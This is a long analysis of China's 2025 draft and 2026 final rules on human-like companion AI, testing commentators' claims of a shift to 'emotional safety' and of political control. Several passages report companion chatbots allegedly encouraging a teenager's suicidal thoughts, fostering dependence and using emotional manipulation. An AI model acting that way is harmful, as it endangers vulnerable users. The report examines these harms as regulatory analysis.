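# How commentators received China's draft rules on human-like AI, and the claim of a shift to "emotional safety"

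## The December 2025 draft and the rules that came before it

On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The typical case is a companion chatbot, a program designed to be a friend, partner, relative or confidant rather than mainly to do tasks. The CAC took comments until 25 January 2026. On 10 April it and four other agencies issued the revised, final measures, which took effect on 15 July.

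Commentators soon disagreed about how to interpret the draft. Winston Ma read it as a move from content safety to "emotional safety". Others saw it as a good set of design rules for chatbots, another instrument of Communist Party control, or mostly a heavy burden on companies. All of these readings depend on a comparison with China's earlier rules, so this section describes those rules first and then the draft.

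### The regulator and its rule-making

Caixin Global's *China proposes limits on AI companion apps to curb addiction* (2025) describes the CAC as China's top internet regulator. Under Article 4 of the draft, the CAC coordinates supervision of human-like AI services nationwide, local cyberspace offices do the same in their own areas, and other ministries act within their existing responsibilities. The provincial offices are important because companies file their safety paperwork with them.

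China has no statute devoted to AI. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a quick commentary on the draft, the lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) contrast this with the European Union and note that the CAC therefore had to rely on other laws. Article 1 of the draft names eight, including the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the regulations on protecting minors online. The CAC's "interim measures" are a lower kind of rule, which ministries issue under existing laws.

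The previous round, the generative AI measures of 2023, is the clearest example of how a draft of this sort becomes binding. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) asked for public comments on 11 April 2023 and published the final text on 13 July, according to DataGuidance's *China*, a notice from a legal information service. According to the decree printed with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Chinese text of the measures, a CAC executive meeting approved them on 23 May and six other bodies, including the ministries of education and public security, agreed to them. The heads of all seven signed the order, which was dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August.

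The companion rules went through the same steps more slowly. Members of the public could send comments by email or post to the bureau for network management technology at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reported the joint release of the final text on 10 April. A Japanese law firm's translation of the CAC's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) identifies the rules as Order No. 21, co-signed by the national planning commission, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator.

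Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, explain that Chinese officials now tend to write fairly general requirements into a regulation and leave definitions and test methods to technical standards. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes these standards. The standard for the 2023 measures arrived several months after the regulation, but a later rule on labelling AI-generated content took effect on the same day as its standard, 1 September 2025. By February 2026, TC260 had already called for submissions for a standard to accompany the draft on AI companions, which was still under revision.

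### Content safety: the 2023 measures and the test standard

Content safety means regulating what an AI system produces. It was the core of the 2023 measures, which apply to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) uses China Law Translate's English version, in which Article 4 begins with a duty to uphold the core socialist values, an official Communist Party list. The same clause prohibits incitement to subversion or separatism, the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, damage to the nation's image, violence, obscenity, and false or harmful information.

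Other articles help enforce this list. Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of the content, so a company is responsible for its chatbot's output much as a publisher is responsible for what it publishes. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to avoid it and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

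The 2023 measures already covered psychological harm and dependence on AI. Article 4 forbids endangering other people's physical and psychological well-being, and Article 10 requires providers to take effective measures against minors' overreliance on or addiction to generative AI. Singer and Sheehan call the addiction provision vague and say neither details nor enforcement followed. Even so, the provision means that the 2025 draft was not the first Chinese rule to mention dependence on AI.

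TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), released in February 2024 to support the measures, shows more clearly what content safety meant in daily practice. It lists 31 risks. Eight are kinds of content that violate the core socialist values, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including their physical or mental health. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as psychological counselling.

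A company tests its training data against this list before it tests the model. It first samples each source and must not collect from any where more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". It checks the material again after collection. Staff then read at least 4,000 items chosen at random from all the training data, and at least 96% must be free of all 31 risks. A second check uses keyword lists and automatic classifiers on at least 10% of the data and requires a 98% pass rate. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

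To test the model's outputs, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every risk. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90% of the answers must pass, whether people, keywords or a classifier judge them. The model must also decline at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the questions that it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by having the model refuse every sensitive question. The company must also take measures, such as suspending service, against a user who enters illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day.

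A full national standard based on this document took effect on 1 November 2025, eight weeks before the companion draft appeared. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass mark for outputs. It also requires providers of services suitable for minors to let guardians set anti-addiction measures, such as time limits. The 2024 document had a similar line but didn't give time limits as an example.

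Nearly all of these tests score single answers to single questions. A companion chatbot could pass them if it never produced a forbidden sentence, but a regulator would learn nothing from the result about a user who talked to it for six hours every night.

### Why companions became a concern

The Chinese government had been encouraging this industry, though by the time of the draft it was also growing uneasy about AI companions. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) recount in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the national AI plan of 2017 called for assistant products capable of emotional interaction, and that the State Council's "AI+" opinions of 2025 called for faster development of companion-type applications.

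Video games had earlier caused similar unease. Singer and Sheehan point to China's long record of rules against internet addiction among young people. These rules substantially limit the time minors may spend on video games, ban them from using phones during school, and require mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode" that parents can turn on. Singer and Sheehan describe the draft as the first time these tools were applied to AI systems. Several of the draft's requirements (the time reminder, the guardian controls and the minor mode) resemble the gaming rules.

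The scale of AI use also played a part, though the figures cited are less precise than they seem. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put the number of generative AI users in China above 515 million, but that covers every use of the technology, from homework to coding, not just companion chatbots. The same article cites a survey in *Frontiers in Psychology* in which 45.8% of Chinese university students had used an AI chatbot in the previous 30 days, and those who had were significantly more depressed than those who had not. Such a survey cannot show whether chatbot use made students depressed or whether depressed students were more likely to use chatbots.

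The most influential case came from the United States. Sewell Setzer, a teenager in Florida, killed himself after forming an attachment to a character on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to personas (characters with a set personality). His mother sued the company and Google, alleging that her son had become deeply invested in the character and that it had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties had settled by February 2026, so her allegations were never tested at trial. Singer and Sheehan report that people in Chinese policy circles frequently cite the case, and that China had seen no incident as widely publicized. But there were domestic cases. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* mentions a Chinese teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under the influence of its suggestive conversations.

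Character.AI also appears in the official explanation of the draft, written by Li Qiangzhi, a deputy director at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises his explanation. Li cited the American lawsuits and the penalties that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on Replika, another companion app. He sorted the dangers into leaks of intimate data, irrational emotional dependence that can end in withdrawal from real social life, and harm to vulnerable people where age checks and content filters are poor. He also noted that lawmakers, regulators and courts in several countries had taken up the subject at about the same time, with new laws in California and New York and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission.

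TC260 identified emotional dependence on AI as a risk before the CAC wrote any duties. It released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, during National Cybersecurity Week (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The framework, a revision of a 2024 first edition, lists principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines. According to its passage on companions, quoted in China Daily (2025), products built on human-like interaction can make users emotionally dependent, which then affects their behaviour and creates social and ethical risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that this risk appeared alongside other concerns about reliance on AI, such as the loss of independent learning and research.

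According to China Daily, the framework also has a broader passage next to that one, about the existing social order and how AI upsets conventional views on employment, childbirth and education. The framework thus included concern for both lonely users and social order, and the later dispute over the draft is largely about which concern motivated it.

### Definition and scope

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), the notice that opened the consultation, contains the whole draft in 32 articles.

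Article 2 applies the rules to products that simulate human personality traits, patterns of thinking and styles of communication, and that interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio, video or other means. The products must also serve the public in mainland China. 贾 and 龙 interpret this as covering foreign companies that offer such services into China from abroad. Article 30 extends the term "provider" to individuals. Geopolitechs adds that the rules exclude companies' internal tools, products for overseas users, and tools such as speech-to-text that are not designed to act like a person.

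The draft does not define "emotional interaction", although the term helps determine which services it covers. Virtual girlfriends and boyfriends are plainly covered. General-purpose chatbots are a harder case, since most talk in a human manner and respond to feelings that users bring up. Singer and Sheehan thought the wording could cover nearly every public chatbot, but doubted that the CAC would want the consequences. Some duties concerning minors and exit apply to "emotional companionship services", a narrower term that the draft also leaves undefined.

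The opening articles are only partly restrictive. Article 3 provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision, graded by type and level of risk, and aims to prevent abuse and loss of control. Article 6 encourages providers to expand into fields such as cultural communication and companionship for the elderly, as long as they have shown the service to be safe and the resulting applications fit the core socialist values.

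### Banned content and banned manipulation

Article 7 lists prohibitions, some old and some new. The first are familiar content-safety rules. Providers and users may not generate or spread material that endangers national security, harms the nation's honour and interests, undermines ethnic unity, carries on illegal religious activities, or spreads rumours that disturb the economy and society. The list then covers obscenity, gambling, violence, incitement to crime, insult and defamation. Illegal religious activities are not among the examples in Article 4 of the 2023 measures.

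The next items on the list cover conduct towards the user. A service may not make false promises that seriously affect how users behave, and it may not damage their relationships with other people. It may not encourage, glorify or hint at suicide or self-harm, or injure a user's dignity and mental health through verbal abuse or emotional manipulation. It also may not use manipulative algorithms, misleading information or "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions. The last specific item returns to state security and bans coaxing classified or sensitive information out of people.

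Article 9 applies the same concerns to product design. Providers must not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or cause addiction and dependence. They must be able to protect users' mental health, guide them on emotional boundaries and warn them of dependence. They must also include safety measures from the design stage and maintain them until the service closes.

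Article 10 sets rules for training data. It first requires datasets to conform to the core socialist values and reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Some of the later rules are routine technical measures: cleaning and labelling the data, guarding against poisoning (the planting of corrupt data to change a model's behaviour), checking synthetic data, and keeping sources lawful and traceable.

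### Watching for dependence, and interrupting it

Article 11 contains the duties with the least precedent in the earlier AI rules. Providers must be able to recognise a user's state, assess the user's emotions and degree of dependence on the product while protecting privacy, and take "necessary measures" to intervene when they find extreme emotion or addiction. The draft sets no numerical threshold for dependence and gives no method for measuring it.

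The draft requires more of providers as the danger to the user increases. If a user shows signs of a serious risk to life, health or property, the system must promptly send prepared replies that comfort the user, encourage them to seek help and offer a way to reach professional help. If a user clearly expresses an intention to kill or harm themselves, a person must take over the conversation, and the provider must promptly try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must collect those contact details when minors and elderly people register. Singer and Sheehan called the human takeover "striking and logistically complicated", and objections to it came quickly.

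Several lighter interruptions apply to everyone. Providers must tell users prominently that they are dealing with an AI (Article 16). They must repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice at first use, at each new login, and whenever they detect signs of excessive dependence. After two hours of continuous use, they must also prompt users to take a break (Article 17), though adults can dismiss the prompt and carry on. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires a similar reminder every three hours. According to Geopolitechs, that reminder applies where the company knows the user is a minor.

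Article 18 bars providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave. The provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks, whether by pressing a button or typing a keyword. A character that pleads with the user to stay after such a request would seem to break this article. Article 19 requires a company that withdraws a feature or suffers a breakdown to handle it properly, through advance notice or a public statement.

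### Minors and the elderly

A guardian must expressly consent before a provider offers emotional companionship to a minor, which in Chinese law means anyone under 18. Article 12 also lets the guardian receive real-time safety alerts, read a summary of how the child uses the service, block particular characters, limit the hours and prevent spending. Every provider must build a minor mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Providers must be able to identify users who are probably minors while protecting their privacy, and must switch them into that mode and offer a way to appeal mistakes.

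Article 13 requires providers to guide elderly users towards naming an emergency contact, and to notify that person if a danger to life, health or property arises during use. (Article 11 is stricter and makes the contact a required field at sign-up; the drafters seem not to have reconciled the two.) Article 13 also bans services that simulate an elderly user's relatives or people in a specific relationship to them. A chatbot that imitates an elderly widow's late husband would be illegal even if she agreed to it, because the article has no exception for consent. It has no equivalent ban for younger adults.

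### Conversations as training data

People tell companion chatbots things they tell nobody else, and companies value those conversations for improving their models. Article 15 bars providers from using interaction data or sensitive personal information for training unless the user gives separate consent, which means agreeing to that specific use rather than to a bundle of general terms. Laws and administrative regulations may allow exceptions.

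This reversed the default under the national standard in force since November 2025, which lets companies train on what users type as long as they offer a convenient way to switch this off, such as one no more than four clicks from the main screen. The standard already required separate consent for sensitive personal information, and the draft extended this to all interaction data. Geopolitechs said that nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China had training switched on by default, and it expected the change to make such data almost impossible to obtain. The change became one of the main complaints from the industry's side.

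Article 14 adds security duties such as encryption and access control. It bars providers from giving conversations to third parties without explicit consent. Sharing data from minor mode also requires the guardian's separate consent. Users can delete their chat history, and guardians can ask the provider to delete a minor's. The draft does not mention the minor's own wishes. Providers must also audit their handling of minors' data every year, or hire a professional body to do it.

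### Assessment, supervision and penalties

Much of the press coverage gave the draft's size thresholds, which are easy to misread as an exemption for small providers. Article 21 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office once it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The same duty applies to any provider that launches a human-like interactive service or adds such a function to an existing product, even a startup with 500 users. Major changes that come with new technology also trigger an assessment, as do possible threats to national security, the public interest or people's rights, and the CAC can name further circumstances.

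The assessment in Article 22 differs a good deal from the tests in the 2024 standard because it also covers the product's users. The provider must report how many users it has, how old they are and how long they use the product. It must also describe how it identifies people at high risk, what it does in an emergency and how human takeover works, and account for complaints and its compliance with Articles 8 to 20. The assessment still covers content, since Article 8 requires content management technology and staff in proportion to the size of the product, and Article 10 covers training data.

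Under Article 23, when a user presents a major safety risk, the provider must restrict their functions or suspend or end their service, keep the records and report to the authorities. The draft does not specify the kind of risk, and the wording could cover a person in crisis as well as someone using the chatbot for something illegal.

Under the draft, the CAC oversees providers through the system it already used for other algorithms. Companies file their algorithms, and the regulator reviews the filings annually (Article 25). Provincial offices review the assessment reports each year and may inspect a company on site (Article 26). App stores must check that a companion app has its assessment and filing in order, and refuse or remove it if it breaks the rules (Article 24). The draft also supports companies with a state-backed "sandbox" platform where they can try out and safety-test new products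 (Article 27).

The penalties look modest, and the draft sets no fines of its own. If the CAC or a provincial office finds a serious risk, or an incident has happened, it can summon the company's legal representative or its head to a meeting and demand corrections (Article 28). For violations, Article 29 refers to the penalties in existing laws. Where those laws set none, the authorities can warn the company, criticise it publicly and set a deadline for corrections. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Article 21 of the 2023 measures sets out almost the same sequence of penalties. A company whose only product is a companion app would have the most to fear from suspension.

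## Winston Ma's reading: from content safety to emotional safety

CNBC reported on the draft on 29 December 2025, two days after the CAC released it, and quoted Winston Ma, an adjunct professor at NYU School of Law. Ma said that, compared with China's earlier AI rules, the draft "highlights a leap from content safety to emotional safety". CNBC also paraphrased him as saying that the rules would be the world's first attempt to regulate AI with human-like characteristics. Wilkins's Futurism article, *China Planning Crackdown on AI That Harms Mental Health of Users*, repeated both claims, quoting the first and paraphrasing the second.

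The articles that repeat the phrase "emotional safety" include no definition of it from Ma and no argument beyond his one sentence. The phrase most naturally means protection from emotional harm by AI, such as manipulation and dependence, rather than from forbidden words and images. If Ma meant that, he was making a claim about what the draft contains, which readers can check against the text.

### How the phrase travelled

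Other outlets soon credited Ma's words to other people. Ars Technica presented CNBC's paraphrase of the "world's first" claim as a direct quote from Ma. His original wording may have been narrower.

Mashable's *China drafting first of its kind emotional safety regulation for AI*, which relied on CNBC's translation of the draft, credited the focus on emotional safety to the government, saying that Chinese regulators wanted to focus "not only on content safety but emotional safety". Digital Watch's *New Chinese rules target AI chatbots and emotional manipulation* said that "officials" described the move from content to emotional safety and that "experts", in the plural, thought the rules could be a world first. Neither article mentions Ma.

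By May 2026, at least one commentator was treating the phrase as official terminology. Jan Krikke wrote in Asia Times that the draft focuses on "what regulators call" emotional safety. The article also misstates the penalties. It says non-compliance leads to immediate suspension, substantial fines and personal liability for executives, but the draft's penalties are much milder.

Not all of the early coverage used the phrase. Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* did not quote Ma. It reported that human-like systems would have to espouse core socialist values and protect national security, and only then covered the provisions on suicide and mental health, so its readers would have formed a different impression of the draft.

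The misattribution matters because a statement from the CAC would be evidence of what the drafters intended, while Ma's remark is an outside lawyer's interpretation, made within two days of the draft's publication.

### Whether Chinese officials use the term

The literal Chinese equivalent of "emotional safety", 情感安全, appears neither in the draft's 32 articles nor in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice opening the consultation. The draft uses the word for "emotional" to describe interaction, manipulation, traps, boundaries and companionship, but never joins it to the word for "safety". "Content safety" comes close to appearing, since Article 10 directs providers to improve the safety of the content their models generate.

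Article 9 better supports Ma's reading. It groups the duties on mental health, emotional boundaries and dependence together as "safety capabilities" (安全能力). 安全 can mean either safety or security, and the English translation on Geopolitechs uses "security capabilities". Either way, the drafters classed emotional protection as a kind of safety, though they did not coin a name for it.

Ma's phrase "emotional safety" covers much of what Li Qiangzhi described in the official explanation of the draft, but Li classified the risks differently. According to Geopolitechs, he listed emotional dependence as an ethical risk, and poor age checks and content filtering as safety risks. He gave the regulation three aims: to uphold human dignity, to prevent addiction and dependency, and to protect life and safety.

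Chinese comments on the final measures also use other terms. Huanqiu's *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范* quotes Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, who argues that the risks of human-like services differ fundamentally from those of ordinary AI. Zhang lists emotional dependence and social alienation, the manipulation of people's thinking and values, and dangers to mental health and safety. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) cites a CAC official who said the measures were meant to promote the sound development and regulated application of these services. The December notice opened with almost the same wording.

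Several law firms nevertheless noticed the same change as Ma, though each labelled it differently. The Irish firm William Fry, in *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*, described psychological harm and emotional dependency as "first-order safety issues" in the draft, which it considered a departure from existing AI rules. Among Chinese lawyers, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, wrote that regulators' attention now extends beyond algorithm performance and content compliance. They named the core risk "anthropomorphic inducement", meaning roughly that a product leads people on by seeming human. Fang, Dong and Yuan (2026), in *AI Companionship Without Manipulation*, called the final measures a "relationship-safety framework".

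"Emotional safety" is Ma's term, but the observation behind it is fairly common. The lawyers who share that observation advise companies on compliance and have a practical reason to tell clients where a new rule differs from the old ones, so their agreement is some evidence that it is correct.

### Testing "the world's first"

The claim is wrong as CNBC worded it, because at least one regulator had already acted against a companion chatbot and two American states had passed laws on the subject.

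In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned Replika over risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people, according to Asia Times. The app's character remembers past conversations, checks on the user's mood and may serve as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Geopolitechs reports that the authority ordered the company to suspend its data processing and fix its age checks. Italy was therefore regulating a human-like AI for its possible effects on users' emotions almost three years before the Chinese draft. But the decision applied to one company under general privacy law. Italy wrote no new rules for companion chatbots, so competitors could only infer from the case what they had to do.

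The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has general rules that cover companion chatbots. It bans AI systems that cause harm by significantly changing people's behaviour through techniques they cannot consciously detect. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses linked to age or mental condition to influence decisions harmfully. Geopolitechs concludes that a companion bot designed to hook its users, or one that pushed vulnerable people towards self-harm, would clearly break these bans. That seems too confident about the first kind of bot, because a company could make a chatbot very hard to give up without such undetectable techniques, and a regulator would still have to prove harm.

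The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine. This duty is in Article 50 of the final text, although Asia Times cites it by its number in an earlier version. The bans on manipulation had applied since February 2025, but the disclosure duty did not yet apply when the CAC published its draft.

Neither part of the Act treats companions as a separate category. Asia Times points out that the Act does not name emotional dependency or attachment as a distinct harm. Consumer companion apps are also not automatically classified as "high-risk", which would subject them to strict checks before they reach the market. According to Geopolitechs, the European Commission could add them to the high-risk list later, and emotional dependence would be a good reason to do so because it makes users vulnerable.

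The American laws weaken the claim most because they deal specifically with companions. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, just over seven weeks before the draft appeared. California's SB 243 had been signed by then and took effect on 1 January 2026, during the Chinese consultation. Both require disclosure that the companion is a machine and procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. A Mashable article with "first of its kind" in its headline reported that the Chinese proposals mirror several of California's provisions.

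Chinese experts don't seem to have claimed that China was first. Li cited the New York and California laws when explaining the draft, along with the Italian case. *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin Yanyan et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on American policy, credits the two states with starting the substantive regulation of human-like AI worldwide. The draft probably also borrows from American regulation. Singer and Sheehan suspect that its similarities to SB 243 are no coincidence, since people in Chinese AI policy follow American regulation closely and often adapt what they find useful.

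A narrower version of the claim holds. The draft was probably the first proposal by a national government for rules devoted to human-like interactive AI, and it required companies to prevent emotional dependence in adults as well as children. The United States has no federal law on AI companions, and the EU has no separate category for them. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an August 2026 analysis by Mollie Feng, finds that the United States still has no statute for adults resembling China's general rule against inducing dependency. Feng adds that China treats sustained emotional interaction as a distinct category of product and requires an assessment before launch. American states mostly enforce companies' duties after launch, through lawsuits and penalties.

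Even this version depends on the date. In December 2025, New York's law was in force, while China's rules were a draft open for comment. They became binding only in July 2026.

### Counting the articles

Ma's other claim, the "leap", is a matter of proportion, which can be roughly measured by counting articles. The table sorts the articles of the draft and of the 2023 generative AI measures by main subject. "Emotional or relational" covers duties to protect users' mental state, their independence from the product and their ties to other people. "Procedural" covers management systems, complaints, assessments, filings, inspections and penalties.

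| Main subject | Draft of December 2025 | Measures of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0 | 4 (Articles 4, 9, 12, 14) |
| Emotional or relational | 7 (Articles 9, 11–13, 16–18) | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 (Article 7) | 1 (Article 10) |
| Data | 3 (Articles 10, 14, 15) | 3 (Articles 7, 8, 11) |
| Procedural | 12 (Articles 8, 19–29) | 8 (Articles 13, 15–21) |
| Aims, scope, encouragement and definitions | 9 (Articles 1–6, 30–32) | 8 (Articles 1–3, 5, 6, 22–24) |
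| Total | 32 | 24 |

The largest group of articles in the draft is procedural, so most of the document is about neither content nor emotions. But of the fourteen articles that tell providers how to design and run the service (Articles 7 to 20), seven are mainly emotional or relational, three concern data, three are procedural, and Article 7 is mixed.

Article 7 lists eight prohibitions. The first three ban kinds of content, and the next three concern what the service does to its user. The last two cover the extraction of secrets and anything else that existing law forbids. This division is a little artificial, because a message that encourages suicide is forbidden content and also harms the person reading it.

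Some of these placements are debatable. Article 9 covers safety duties over the whole life of the product before turning to mental health and dependence, and Article 16, the duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI, could count as simple transparency. Without those two, the emotional group falls from seven articles to five. It rises to ten if they stay and three others are added: Article 7, Article 19 on the withdrawal of a service (which may distress people attached to a character) and Article 23 on users who present a major safety risk. On any of these counts, the draft has far more on emotional safety than the 2023 measures.

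The 2023 measures address dependence only in Article 10's clause on minors. The rest of that article requires providers to state whom their service is for and to guide people in using it properly. Adults who became dependent on a chatbot could cite only the general phrase on mental health in Article 4.

No article in the draft is mainly about content, but four address it. Article 7 contains prohibitions, Articles 6 and 10 refer to core socialist values, and Article 8 includes a content management duty.

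This count gives every article equal weight, though some matter more than others. A single violation of the national security item could cost a company more than a missing break reminder. The count reflects where the drafters focused their new provisions. They had less reason to write at length about content because the 2023 measures and their supporting standards already covered it in detail.

### What kind of shift

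"A leap from content safety to emotional safety" could mean that the state has begun to regulate something different, that companies must do different things, or that new controls have replaced the old ones. The draft rules support some of these interpretations much more strongly than others.

The rules did shift regulation from single answers to the course of a relationship. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely user every evening that it has missed him and wishes he would stay longer. No single message is illegal, and the harm, if there is any, builds up over months. Under the draft, the same messages could be evidence that the company had made dependence a design goal, which Article 9 forbids. Just Security describes the target of the final measures as emotional dependency itself, "apart from anything a chatbot might say".

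Ma's term "emotional safety" is slightly too narrow, because the draft also protects users' ties to other people. A contented user who had dropped all his friends for a chatbot would still be a problem. Xin's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), which compares the draft with the New York and California laws, identifies this concern with social ties as the main difference. In Xin's account, American law leaves the terms of an artificial relationship to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and treats the risk as one to their social relationships and to society's values. Fang and colleagues' term, "relationship safety", fits this part of the draft better than Ma's.

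The change was also more gradual than the word "leap" implies. Chinese rules had mentioned minors' addiction to AI since 2023, and TC260 had listed emotional dependence as a risk three months before the draft. The draft mainly extended the concern to adults. A Tencent Research Institute survey suggests why that might matter. The respondents were 2,903 Chinese internet users aged 18 to 40, all too old for the 2023 addiction clause to cover. Asked where they would take a thought that was hard to tell anyone, 56.0% chose an AI and 14.4% a real person, Huanqiu reports. However, Tencent sells AI products, and the figures describe stated preferences, not dependence or harm.

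The strongest part of Ma's case is that companies would also have had new work to do. The 2023 clause required "effective measures" without specifying them. A provider that fully complied might still have had no staff, software or procedures for assessing dependence or taking over a conversation in an emergency.

But the new duties lacked the kind of standard that makes content safety enforceable. The standard for the 2023 measures gives companies a list of risks and a pass mark, so a regulator can fail a chatbot with some precision for its answers on Chinese history, for example. The draft had no equivalent for dependence, which its safety assessment covered mostly by referring to other articles. Just Security finds the same weakness in the final measures, whose assessment covers eight areas but does not score emotional dependence as one of them.

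Nothing in the draft's text supports the idea that emotional safety replaced content safety. The draft does not repeal or suspend any part of the 2023 measures, and a companion chatbot that generates text for the Chinese public falls under both. The draft's list of prohibitions opens with national security. When the final measures were about to take effect, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also put content requirements first in its summary, ahead of safety assessments and anti-addiction measures.

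Ma may not have meant that emotional safety would replace content safety, and one spoken sentence is weak evidence either way. But his wording suggests it, because a leap from one to the other leaves the first behind. Singer and Sheehan described the draft better when they called it a "significant expansion" of China's AI governance beyond its early focus on content controls. Mashable's "not only" was also closer to the text than Ma's phrase, even though Mashable attributed the idea to the wrong people. Under the draft, a company launching a companion app would still have had to keep its chatbot from producing politically forbidden content, and would also have had to monitor how conversations affected its users.

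## The reading of the draft as political control

Ma reads the draft as centred on protecting users. A less friendly reading is that a government that already censors what people can read is extending its control to the chatbots they confide in. This reading rests on separate arguments about speech, surveillance and social order (in practice, marriage and birth rates), and the draft's text supports some of them much better than others.

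### The ideological test

Much of the background comes from Stu Woo's *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025), a post on an American politics site, quoted it on 24 December, three days before the CAC released the draft. Woo was describing China's existing controls on chatbots, not the new rules, but anyone who read about both in the same week could easily have connected them.

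According to Woo, the government considers AI crucial to the economy and the military but fears that chatbots' answers could lead people to question Party rule. Under rules formalised in November 2025, companies must filter politically sensitive material out of their training data and pass an ideological test before releasing a chatbot. They must also label AI-generated material so that the authorities can trace it. The authorities said they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI content in a three-month campaign. The national emergency plan now lists AI as a threat alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

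The test has 2,000 questions, and Woo reported that specialised agencies now help companies pass it. These details match the TC260 standard. The term "ideological test" is only partly accurate, because under that standard companies write the questions themselves, and only eight of the 31 risks the questions must cover concern the core socialist values.

Still, politics matters more in this system than eight risks out of 31 would suggest. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, points out that violations of the core socialist values come first on the list. It distinguishes the question bank from the usual safety tests on subjects such as suicide or radicalisation. The CAC also tests models itself. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 *Financial Times* report that officials were putting batches of questions, many on politically sensitive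 subjects, to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies. So the CAC was checking chatbots for ideology at least 17 months before it published the companion draft.

Much of the censorship seems to happen after training. Woo reports that when American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers, many of the restrictions disappeared. A companion app running in China would normally be subject to both the restrictions trained into the model and the service's filters on its answers.

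Woo's article also contains evidence against a purely political account. People familiar with the government's thinking said it was reluctant to regulate too much because China might fall behind the United States. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) made this hesitation the main point of its summary. Researchers outside China told Woo that Chinese chatbots were often safer by some measures and less likely to steer people towards self-harm. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote the February 2026 analysis of the draft, said that political content had always been the Party's top priority, but that some people in the system "deeply care" about AI's other effects on society, especially on children.

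### Who has made the argument about this draft

Few commentators appear to have argued explicitly that the companion rules are a means of political control. The bluntest statement is a line above a Reuters report, Gao and Woo's *China Issues Draft Rules for AI Simulating Human Personality* (2025), on a website that republished it. The line describes government scrutiny of human-like AI as "another way to tighten political control". The website probably added the line, and the report does not support it. Liangping Gao and Ryan Woo (not the *Journal*'s Stu Woo) wrote that Beijing was trying to shape the industry by strengthening safety and ethical requirements, and they mentioned national security only in their last paragraph.

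Other critics have objected to particular provisions. The scholar Jeremy Daum criticised the provision for humans to take over conversations, and Sofi, who defended the draft's approach to chatbot design in January 2026, had reservations about surveillance. China Media Project's analysis concerns the general test standard, not this draft. Since nobody in this group sets out the whole case for reading the draft as political control, the fairest test is to compare a strong form of each argument with the draft's articles.

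### Speech

The argument about speech starts from the draft's political language. Article 7's prohibitions begin with national security and national honour, Article 6 calls for applications that fit the core socialist values, and Article 10 applies those values to training data.

Some commentators read more into these clauses than they contain. Baker Botts, an American law firm, wrote that all AI-generated content would have to conform to the core socialist values. The draft has no such rule. Article 6 mentions the values while encouraging providers to expand into new fields, and Article 10 covers training data, not output. The firm's summary is still close to right about Chinese law, because the 2023 measures require generative AI services, including companion chatbots, to uphold the values.

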